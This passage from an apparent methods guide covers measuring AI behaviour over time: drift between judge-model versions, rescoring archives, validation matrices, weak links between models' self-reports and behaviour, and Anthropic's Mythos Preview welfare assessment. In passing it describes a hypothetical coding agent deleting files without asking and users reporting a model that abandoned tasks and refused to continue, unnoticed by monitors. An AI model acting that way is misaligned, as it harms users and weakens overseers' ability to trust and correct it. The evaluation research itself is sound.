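Zhang and Esposito also looked at support tickets, which do not pass through the reviewers. From May to mid-September, the number of interview-related tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. Tickets per estimated interview fell by about 7% a month, and interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical issues on the same dashboard.

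The tickets support the direction of the adjusted trend, but they can't confirm its size. Only some candidates complain after a bad interview, and that share may have changed over the summer, when fewer applicants came through referrals. The ticket records also start in May, too late to check the spring scores.

### What the overlap design cannot identify

Overlap between raters does not help if they all change together. Suppose A and B had both become more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month while the agent stayed the same. The gap between them would have stayed at 0.79, and both the adjusted trend and A's own trend would have shown a rise of 0.1 a month, almost exactly the adjusted trend Zhang and Esposito found. They had to assume there was no such drift. The tickets make it less likely that drift explains the whole rise, but a smaller shared drift could still have inflated the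 estimate.

The interviews may also have changed. The share that were for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and the recordings lack the information about the job and the candidate's equipment needed to adjust for such changes. The data also do not show which reviewer was right, or whether the evaluation programme caused any of the improvement, because every part of the service was evaluated.

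The company could test for shared drift by mixing some March recordings into the August batch without telling the reviewers the dates. If reviewer A scored those recordings 0.3 higher than in March, A's standard would have moved by about that much. This check takes little work with human reviewers and even less with judge models.

### A new judge version is a new rater

A company that replaces its judge model replaces its whole panel of raters at once, usually with no period in which both the old and new judges are used. Developers' own reports have this problem. OpenAI warns in its August update on GPT-5.6 that graders and other measurement details change over time. Readers should therefore not directly compare the new results with those in earlier system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) unless the new table includes the older model.

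Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much judges differ by having 12 models score student essays. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Every judge scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, but kept the plan in the author's own version control, and it became public only afterwards.

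The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. All 12 judges correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores any constant difference. On a second set of English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the most extreme of 11 judges will differ more than two people do. But when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

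The study also included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Replacement | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | No clear change |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain, and newer judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. This finding depends on the measure of agreement. Sunkavalli used a weighted kappa, which falls when one rater is consistently stricter. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the correlation with human marks rose slightly, from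 0.51 to 0.53, so a team that watched only the correlation would have missed a drop of 133 points.

Severity matters most when a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. Severity seemed to matter less for choosing between judges. Correcting for it swapped some neighbours in a ranking of the judges by agreement. No swap was larger than chance could produce, but the test could have detected only large ones.

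Sunkavalli also tested for halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression affects the marks for separate criteria. An improvement in style could then also raise the marks for accuracy, which would mislead a team tracking several criteria over time. The planned comparison suggested slightly more halo in the judges than in trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When Sunkavalli compared the judges with two human raters on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. It remains unclear whether judges and people differ in halo. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the six cheaper judges that Sunkavalli tried.

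These results come from essays and from models on one hosting platform, where the serving software may have changed along with the weights. The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from correction websites that did not identify their markers. This makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the gaps between judges.

### Rescoring archived outputs

A team can create the missing overlap after the event if it has kept the system's old outputs. Suppose the invented assistant's 78% in May came from an old judge and its 74% in August from a new one. The team gives both judges both sets of answers:

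| | May answers | August answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 78% | 79% |
| New judge | 73% | 74% |

The columns show that the new judge is 5 points stricter, and the rows show that the assistant's pass rate rose by 1 point. The original comparison, 78% against 74%, used diagonally opposite cells and so mixed the two changes.

If the old judge is no longer available, the bottom row is enough to compare the assistant's answers on one standard. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider classed it as a legacy model, so a team cannot count on having both rows. Having both helps a team check whether the judges differ only in severity. If the old judge had given the August answers 75%, its score would have fallen by 3 points while the new judge's rose by 1. The judges would then be applying different criteria as well as different levels of strictness,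 and no single correction for severity would reconcile their scores.

Rescoring measures the effect of changing judges more precisely than it measures the change in the assistant, because both judges grade the same answers. If the new judge rescores 200 answers from May, failing 12 that the old judge passed and passing 2 that the old judge failed, its pass rate is 5 points lower, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error for the change in the assistant is more than 4 points if the two months used different items.

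The archive can be small if the team only needs to detect a change in the judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays with both versions detected any one of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, and about 100 essays were enough for the 19-point shift. The team can also use human marks for the archived work to correct the judge's level. After Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 marked essays, the false decline of 133 points between the two Sonnet versions almost disappeared on average. Individual marks improved less, and Nova Lite still put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

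A provider can also change a judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) therefore has the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers, mixed in with new ones. The labelled answers and their labels stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels shifts, the judge has changed. One betting test, similar to the one from Richter and colleagues, tracks this gap, and another tracks the scores of new answers. If both raise an alarm at about the same time, the procedure attributes the change in scores to the judge.

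Li tried this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers. With 200 labelled answers, one of them rescored for every five new ones, the procedure detected a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It typically needed about 500 answers. A smaller labelled set can give misleading results. With 50 labelled answers, one rescored for every 20 new ones, the procedure wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the test on new answers raised an alarm long before the test on labelled answers did. Since the procedure always attributes the change to the judge when both the judge and the system change, a team should still rescore its archive before deciding that the system is fine.

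A fixed archive gradually stops resembling the system's current output. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that handles this by having people rate about 300 fresh outputs every week, with extra weight on new material. The judge passes if it agrees with the majority about as well as individual raters do. The weekly ratings show whether the judge still works on current material, but they can't replace the archive because the raters could drift too.

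### When one correction is not enough

Adding a constant to every score corrects for a new judge only if that judge is stricter or more lenient by the same amount throughout. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having older and newer versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals.

The newer Qwen model was about 0.33 standard deviations more lenient on both weak and strong proposals, so a constant correction could remove most of the average difference. The newer Gemma model was only 0.11 stricter on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly, so it may well be the better judge. Even so, its scores are not comparable with the old ones, and a constant correction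 would not make them comparable.

The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. No correction can recover differences between proposals that received the same score. Most of the turnover in the top 30% of proposals was not due to this update. Zhang and Yang stress that 59% of the top proposals changed with the update, but that is only 14 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

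Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls before switching to a new judge. If the new judge's scores bunch together, the team should not use it. If it ranks the outputs differently from the old judge, the team should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the level of the scores has shifted, the team can calibrate. Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the order of the checks is more useful than the cut-offs. For a team with a complete archive, rescoring everything is usually simplest because it avoids converting old scores.

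### The many-facet Rasch model

Even a judge with constant severity can produce gaps of different sizes, because scores have a floor and a ceiling. The many-facet Rasch model allows for this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a response score k, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the next lower score. The latent value of the response is θ, the difficulty of the item is δ, the severity of the rater is α, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score k.

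For a simple pass or fail, the left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. If a new judge is one unit stricter on this scale, answers that passed 50% of the time under the old judge now pass 27% of the time, a drop of 23 points. Answers that passed 95% of the time now pass 87% of the time, a drop of only 8 points. A team that measured the judge's severity on mediocre answers and subtracted 23 points from every pass rate would badly underrate a good system. This risk applies to agents like Zara, which received full marks on most checklist families in more than 90% of recordings.

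The model can also place raters on a common scale when each has scored a different part of the work, as long as overlaps between those parts link the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use it to correct people's ratings of AI output. Sachdeva and Boudol used it to place nine language models on an existing scale, built from human ratings, for hate speech in social media comments. All nine were more likely than the median person to find signs of hatefulness.

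Their results also show why a single severity figure per judge may not be enough, as with Zara's reviewers. When Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary by survey question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models tended to be less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that a comment called for violence, but more likely to label it hate speech. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer, so a team should treat a new grading prompt as a new rater even if the judge model is the same.

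When every judge scores every answer, the model may add little. In Sunkavalli's study, it ranked the judges by severity in the same order as their average scores did. The model also assumes that judges' marks for the same essay are independent once it has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity. Sunkavalli found that the marks were strongly dependent, and so used the model only as a description. The model is most useful when raters have scored different subsets or when many scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. It is no better than the simple regression at detecting a drift that all the raters share, so the team still needs archived outputs.

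## Comparing self-reports, human ratings, judge models and behaviour

Rescoring archived outputs shows whether a judge has become stricter, but not whether its scores measure the right thing. A judge model meant to score caution might instead reward a cautious tone, and do so consistently over time. To check for this, a team needs a second source of evidence with different weaknesses, and has to decide how much weight to give agreement between the two.

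### Traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) is the source of a standard tool for comparing these kinds of evidence. Campbell and Fiske treat every test score as a mixture of the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Two tests can therefore correlate highly because they share a trait or because they share a method. To separate these explanations, they use a matrix of correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

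In an invented example, a team measures caution and wordiness in many AI systems. Each system answers a questionnaire about itself, and people rate its responses to ordinary requests. The table gives the correlations across systems.

| | Caution, self-report | Wordiness, self-report | Caution, human rating | Wordiness, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, self-report | (0.90) | | | |
| Wordiness, self-report | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
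| Caution, human rating | **0.45** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Wordiness, human rating | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The bold figures, which Campbell and Fiske call validity values, compare two methods of measuring the same trait. They should meet four conditions:

1. They should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Values of 0.45 and 0.50 are.
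2. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Here those are only 0.15 and 0.10.
3. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They exceed the 0.35 for human ratings but not the 0.60 for self-reports.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the team uses. Two traits have only one relationship, so a serious check needs at least three.

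The 0.60 correlation between self-reported caution and self-reported wordiness is evidence against the questionnaire, because human ratings show a much weaker link between the two traits. Perhaps some systems agree with almost any statement about themselves. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of variation method variance, and it would affect every trait the team measured with the questionnaire.

A high validity value can also mislead when considered on its own. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both an objective measure of intelligence and an objective measure of effort. The peers may have been rating a general impression.

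Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected contained more method variance than trait variance. In one of the best studies, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits. The assessment staff also rated them, as did teammates who had lived with them for six days. For assertiveness, the correlation was 0.71 between staff and teammate ratings and 0.46 between teammate ratings and self-ratings. For "unshakable poise", the correlations were 0.20 and 0.14. The staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, so Campbell and Fiske relied mainly on the comparison between teammate ratings and self-ratings. In that comparison, even the traits with the strongest evidence had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.46, so it would be unreasonable to expect self-reports and outside ratings of AI systems to agree almost perfectly.

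Campbell and Fiske treat independence between methods as a matter of degree. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with most comparisons falling somewhere in between. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix for language models that uses paraphrases, assigned personas and translations as methods. These variations are useful, but if the same judge scores them all, their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

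### Disagreement that carries information

Clinical psychologists who assess children usually ask several people, such as a parent, a teacher and the child, and these informants seldom agree closely. In 1987, Achenbach and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants across 119 studies, as De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) recount in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. A later analysis of 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014 found the same average.

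Parents and teachers may disagree about a child's behaviour for two main reasons. One is bias, since a depressed parent, for example, may notice and remember more bad behaviour than a teacher does. The other is situational specificity, which means that the child behaves differently at home and at school, and each adult accurately describes what they see. Averaging the reports is sensible if the differences are error, but if they are real, the average doesn't accurately describe the child's behaviour in either place.

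Observing the child in both settings can distinguish between these explanations. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, describe an earlier study that did this for disruptive behaviour. When a parent reported problems and the teacher did not, the child was likely to be disruptive with the parent but not with other adults. A biased parent would not produce that pattern. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* reports that the larger meta-analysis also found closer agreement between informants from the same setting, such as two parents. That fits situational specificity, although two parents may also share a bias.

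Charamut and colleagues object that researchers who use Campbell and Fiske's matrix tend to treat every disagreement as error. The objection applies more to how researchers usually use the matrix than to the matrix itself, since Campbell and Fiske point out that one tester's unwanted method effect may be another's trait. A team can treat "caution in chat" and "caution when using tools" as two traits and measure each with two methods. Charamut and colleagues tested a 2003 proposal by Kraemer and colleagues to choose informants who differ in setting and perspective. Their test involved 134 adolescents and their parents. The third informant was a stranger who watched each adolescent talk to unfamiliar peers, a setting that parents rarely see.

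For an AI assistant, suppose human reviewers of its chats rate it as cautious, while the logs of its work as a coding agent show that it often deletes files without asking. Several kinds of evidence would help to explain the disagreement:

- **The same outputs.** The reviewers can rate the coding transcripts too. If they also find the agent reckless there, behaviour differs by setting. If they call the same deletions cautious, the reviewers and the log count have different standards.
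- **More runs.** If the disagreement fades as the team adds runs, it was random error.
- **A third source in each setting.** Complaints from chat users and from programmers could confirm the difference without relying on either original source.
- **Later events.** If the gap between chat ratings and log counts predicts which systems go on to cause incidents, it is unlikely to be only error.

### What models say about themselves

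Earlier studies had found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, perhaps because the questionnaires were written for people and asked about the wrong traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

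Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each and always in a new conversation. Most items asked the model to rate a statement about itself on a five-point scale. Factor analysis, which groups items that the models answered in similar ways, produced five traits and kept 100 of the items:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
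- guardedness: caution and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: original and opinionated answers
- verbosity: preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and ran each five times per model, which gave 2,500 responses. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on all five traits, and none rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people made 906 ratings of a subset of 300 responses. The correlations across the 25 models were:

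| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human raters and judge models agreed moderately about how the tested models behaved, but self-reports were almost no use for predicting human ratings. The average agreement between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

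Contreras also counted features of the text, which requires no raters. The number of words a model wrote correlated at only 0.12 with its self-reported verbosity, at 0.44 with human ratings of verbosity and at 0.87 with judge models' ratings. The judge models seem to have rated verbosity almost entirely by length, while people seem to have responded to other things as well. Counts can also be poor measures, since Contreras's count of refusal phrases correlated at −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness, when a valid count should correlate positively. Contreras did not interpret this result.

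The averages in the table are all validity values. A general impression shared by humans and judges, such as a preference for polished answers, could raise the 0.51 even if neither source distinguishes the five traits well. Researchers could test for this using Campbell and Fiske's second condition, which requires, for example, that human ratings of guardedness correlate more with judges' ratings of guardedness than with judges' ratings of boldness.

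The result for any one trait is uncertain because the study covers 25 models, some of them closely related. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The evidence is stronger for the average across traits, and it counts against using these self-reports in place of observed behaviour.

### Why high reliability did not help

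The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items in a scale rank the models in much the same order, was at least 0.93 for every trait. Scores also barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

A model that has learned to describe itself as careful will tend to agree with every item about being careful, on every run. Alpha and run-to-run stability would then be high whether or not the model acts carefully. More runs would only measure its self-description more precisely.

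Reliability does limit how high a correlation can be. Two measures of exactly the same trait, with independent errors, correlate at

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

For guardedness, the questionnaire's alpha was 0.94 and the reliability of the human ratings was 0.62, so the two could correlate at up to about 0.76. The observed correlation was −0.14. Unreliable human ratings therefore can't explain the gap, and a more reliable questionnaire would only raise the maximum, which was already far above the observed correlation.

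Even two kinds of self-report disagreed. Contreras had the models rate statements on a five-point scale and also choose among four responses to described scenarios. Both formats were meant to measure the same traits, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The high reliability therefore applies to only one format.

Contreras compared different models at one time, but a team tracking one assistant needs to know whether a questionnaire detects changes in that assistant. A questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect when an assistant becomes more cautious. To test that, a team would have to give the questionnaire to successive versions and see whether changes in the answers match changes in behaviour.

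### When judges agree with the self-report

The self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. An evaluator without human ratings might have concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

Noise could explain only part of the difference. The human averages are less precise because humans rated only 300 responses, while the judge models rated all 2,500, but correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between self-reports and human ratings only to 0.26. Surface features don't explain the difference. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judge ratings rose to 0.67.

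Contreras also asked whether a single property could explain all three measures. If it did, and each measure rose with it, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings would be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and judge models' ratings share something that human ratings lack. One candidate is an idea of what a good assistant is like, which models from different developers have all learned in training.

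This evidence is suggestive at best. The interval for the shortfall includes zero. Comparing 0.53 with 0.18 directly gives a p-value of 0.042, but Contreras did not correct it for multiple tests, and none of the other four traits shows a similar pattern. Even so, a self-report from a similarly trained model may share the judges' biases, so an evaluator also needs human ratings of the same responses.

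### Observers built from the same model

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) replaced self-report with observers' ratings. They had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with a personality profile that included adjectives such as "timid" or "silent" in its instructions. Fifteen observers, also played by GPT-4o, took the roles of friends, family members and colleagues. Each observer talked with the character in five scenarios and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire about its personality.

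The characters' self-reports correlated with their assigned profiles at 0.93 or more on every trait. But the profile was in the prompt, so a character could fill in the questionnaire from it without behaving accordingly. Huang and Hadfi therefore had people rate some of the characters from their conversations. On agreeableness, the human ratings correlated at 0.85 with the observers' average and 0.63 with the self-reports. On openness, the correlations were 0.48 and −0.25. On extraversion, the self-reports' correlation was slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.76. The human dataset was small, so the pattern across traits matters more than any one figure.

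The correlations improved with more observers up to about five to seven, then levelled off. Huang and Hadfi conclude that averaging reduces systematic bias, but this applies only to biases that differ between observers, such as one that comes from playing a colleague. All fifteen observers were GPT-4o, so averaging doesn't remove any bias that comes from the model, as with the correlated judges in the section on variance components.

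The observers and the characters also ran on the same model, GPT-4o, which turned "timid" into dialogue and then checked that dialogue for signs of timidity. If the model has its own conventions for portraying a trait, the observers may recognise them where people don't. On neuroticism, the observers' ratings correlated at 0.86 with the assigned profiles but at only 0.42 with human ratings. Noise in the small human sample might account for much of that gap, but shared conventions would produce the same pattern.

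Fifteen such observers are therefore best counted as fifteen readings from one source. Each had different conversations, so together they sample a character's behaviour more widely than one observer could. Observers from other developers would be more independent, though perhaps not fully. In Hardy and Kim's study of teaching, the 16 models agreed more with one another than with expert observers. A direct test would have several models and several people rate the same dialogues, then measure how closely the two groups agree.

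### Questions that change the state

An evaluator can also measure a model's internal activity with a probe, which is a direction in that activity that researchers find by comparing, for example, happy and sad answers. The probe then gives a score for how happy the current activity looks. This seems more direct than self-report, but it matters when the evaluator takes the reading.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so they would not affect later turns. They read the probe before and after the question.

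Asking for a self-rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far, so any such interruption may have this effect. The self-ratings mostly reflected the model's state after the question. Where ratings and probe scores were significantly and positively related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. A team that compares self-ratings only with later probe readings would overestimate how well the ratings describe the earlier conversation.

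The ratings also failed a version of Campbell and Fiske's test. Each rating should be more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three, but this happened in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking a probe at random would give 8. On a finer measure, the ratings favoured their own probes slightly more than chance. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The ratings therefore carried some information about the states but were poor at separating one from another.

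The most troubling result for anyone tracking change is that average self-ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose over the ten turns while the corresponding probe scores fell. Probes have errors too, so this doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. But Martorell and Bianchi did check the probes in two other ways, one of which was to test whether a judge model could tell which answers they had pushed towards happiness or sadness. Neither the ratings' link with the earlier state nor their specificity improved with model size, although the study did not include the largest commercial models.

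### The Claude Mythos Preview assessment

In April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. The card's welfare assessment is a much larger attempt to combine sources. It examines how the model responds to its own circumstances, in case the model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic says it remains deeply uncertain whether the model has them, but the assessment is a useful example of how to weigh many sources either way.

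| Source | What it covered | Who or what interpreted it | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interviews | About 50 interviews on each of 17 topics | The model's self-ratings and a judge model | Final |
| Manual interviews | Three interviews with extensive background documents | Anthropic researchers | Final |
| Emotion probes | Internal activity on 450 questions about its situation | Probes, compared with a judge model | Final |
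| Deployment data | Coding sessions at Anthropic and use by outside partners | Monitoring models, plus reports from users | Versions in use |
| Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation | 259 manual interviews and automated tests | Eleos | Two intermediate versions |
| Clinical psychiatrist | About 20 hours of sessions | The psychiatrist | An early version |

#### How independent the sources were

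The automated interviews were the least independent source. Mythos Preview answered questions from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and rated its own feelings about each topic. It chose "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases, neutral in 20.9% and "mildly positive" in 33.8%. Mythos Preview itself and a version of Opus 4.6 graded about 2,300 separate automated tests, which included scores for apparent wellbeing.

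For the manual interviews, Anthropic gave the model internal documents and a draft of the assessment. The model mostly agreed with the findings, but not with the description of its hedging as excessive. It could not independently confirm the findings because it had already read the draft, just as the staff in Campbell and Fiske's example had seen other people's ratings before giving their own. The interviews are more useful for the objections the model raised, such as a concern that training might directly shape its self-reports.

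Eleos and the psychiatrist provided independent human judgement, but most of their evidence still came from what the model said. Anthropic had trained the model partly on a document it calls Claude's constitution, which discusses Claude's nature, and Eleos found that the model's stated beliefs closely matched that discussion. Two teams interviewing the same model should therefore hear similar things even if its statements are inaccurate, so their agreement is stronger evidence about the interviewers than about the model's underlying state.

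The emotion probes did not rely on the model's words in the same way. Correlations between their scores and a judge model's ratings of the emotion in the evaluated model's answers ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative the emotion was). Even the highest correlation leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. The probes also respond to the emotions of anyone in the text, including the user or a fictional character. Anthropic took its main readings after each question but before the answer, so they describe the state the question produced. Subtracting the readings taken after plain factual questions should remove some of the effect of being asked anything, but it doesn't recover the model's state before the question.

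#### Where they agreed

The clearest agreement was on hedging. Mythos Preview expressed strong uncertainty about its moral status in every automated interview, and in 83% of them it warned that training made its self-reports unreliable. Eleos also found this hedging. When Anthropic traced examples back to training data, it often found material about uncertainty over a model's own experience. The agreement is therefore good evidence of how the model talks, but weak evidence of anything underlying what it says.

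Several sources also linked negative emotion to repeated failure at a task. Monitoring models detected negative emotion in 1% to 2% of deployment cases, nearly all of which involved failure. In one test, a broken tool returned nothing over 847 attempts, and the reading from an internal probe for desperation rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. The probe, the model's actions and its written comments agreed, but they were not fully independent, because the comments included the word "desperate" and the probe may have responded partly to the text.

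#### Where they disagreed

Anthropic states that the model's self-reports tend to correlate well with its behaviour. Eleos found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. The model said it preferred complex and creative tasks but did not choose them over simple and concrete ones. Yet in Anthropic's test, where the model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, it favoured difficult tasks more strongly than earlier models had.

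These results may differ because the prompts did. Anthropic's standard prompt said that the choice was entirely the model's own, and small changes to such prompts can affect the results. In another test, the model chose a change in its own interest over giving a user minor help 83% of the time when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team, but 59% of the time when it did not. Training may also explain why the original results differ, since Eleos tested intermediate versions of the model. Running both sets of prompts on both versions would separate these explanations.

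The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality but listed anxiety among the model's main emotional states and predicted that it would suppress distress about failure while working. The deployment monitors mostly detected neutral or positive emotion. Long sessions about the model's inner conflicts could bring out anxious language that never appears in a coding session, or the psychiatrist and the monitors could have different standards. Anthropic could test this by having the psychiatrist rate deployment transcripts and running the monitors on the therapy transcripts.

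Several users reported that the model had given up on a task as too difficult and refused to continue. The monitors had missed these cases, but there were enough reports for Anthropic to suspect that they were not isolated incidents. Here, a few complaints from people outside the assessment were more informative than running the same monitors again would have been.

#### What was repeated

Anthropic repeated many measurements, mostly across runs or models rather than across dates. The 50 interviews on each topic show how consistently the model described itself. When Anthropic asked the same trade-off question 30 times in different words and orders, the model gave an answer other than its usual one 8% of the time. Neither result shows whether a pinned version of the model would answer the same way a month later.

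The psychiatrist wrote 475 prompts to test for psychological defences such as denial. A judge model scored the replies and found defences in 15% of Claude Opus 4's, 4% of Opus 4.6's and 2% of Mythos Preview's. The shared prompts and rubric make these figures more comparable than separate assessments would be, but the improvement could still be in how the models talk. Models' ratings of their feelings about their own situation also jumped between generations when Anthropic changed its character training, though Anthropic does not claim that the training caused the jump.

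The sources most independent of Anthropic, Eleos and the psychiatrist, assessed only versions of the model from before training had finished. Eleos tested two of these versions, and the psychiatrist held several sessions a week. If the last stage of training changed the model's behaviour, only Anthropic's own measurements could have detected the change.

Anthropic assessed a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos* that its scores in the automated interviews were similar to those of Mythos Preview. The comparison is useful, but it does not retest either model. Similar training could give both models the same way of describing themselves, so the similarity is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

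## Testing whether the same score still means the same thing

Comparing a model's self-ratings with its successor's makes sense only if both models use the rating scale in the same way. If an assistant rates its own caution at 4 out of 5 before an update and at 3 afterwards, it may have become less cautious, or it may have stopped agreeing with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare men with women, or patients before and after surgery, and they have a standard series of tests for it.

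### What invariance requires

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives a formal definition and credits it to Mellenbergh. A set of scores X is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all possible values. Here x is a pattern of scores, w is the respondent's latent value, v is the group the respondent belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. In words, respondents with the same latent value have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. For an AI system, v can be the version. If the May and August versions of an assistant are equally cautious, any given pattern of answers must be equally likely from either.

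The test can be invariant even if one version is more cautious than the other, as long as caution is the only difference between them that affects the scores.

Meredith's example uses 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old. Men and women differed on the general knowledge test by more than their underlying abilities could explain, almost certainly because the men had more education. A man and a woman with the same abilities would therefore get different scores on it, on average. The invented safety test had a similar fault in its items about a software flaw that the vendor later patched, because an equally cautious assistant would fail more of them in August. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a prompt written to measure uncertainty in one model measures refusal policy in another.

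### The item model

Researchers usually test invariance with a factor model, which breaks each response into parts:

response = intercept + loading × latent value + error.

*Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) explains this as an ordinary regression line. The intercept is the expected response when the latent value is zero. The loading is the slope, or how much the expected response rises with each unit of the latent value. The error covers everything else that affects the response.

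Suppose systems rate their agreement with "I check before deleting files" from 1 to 5, and the latent value is caution, measured in standard deviations from the average system. With an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.5, a system one standard deviation above average has an expected response of 3.5. If an update raises the intercept to 3.4 without changing caution, the expected response becomes 3.9. If the update instead lowers the loading to 0.2, the expected response falls to 3.2. For a system one standard deviation below average, the same change in loading raises the expected response from 2.5 to 2.8, so a change in loading makes some systems look less cautious and others more cautious.

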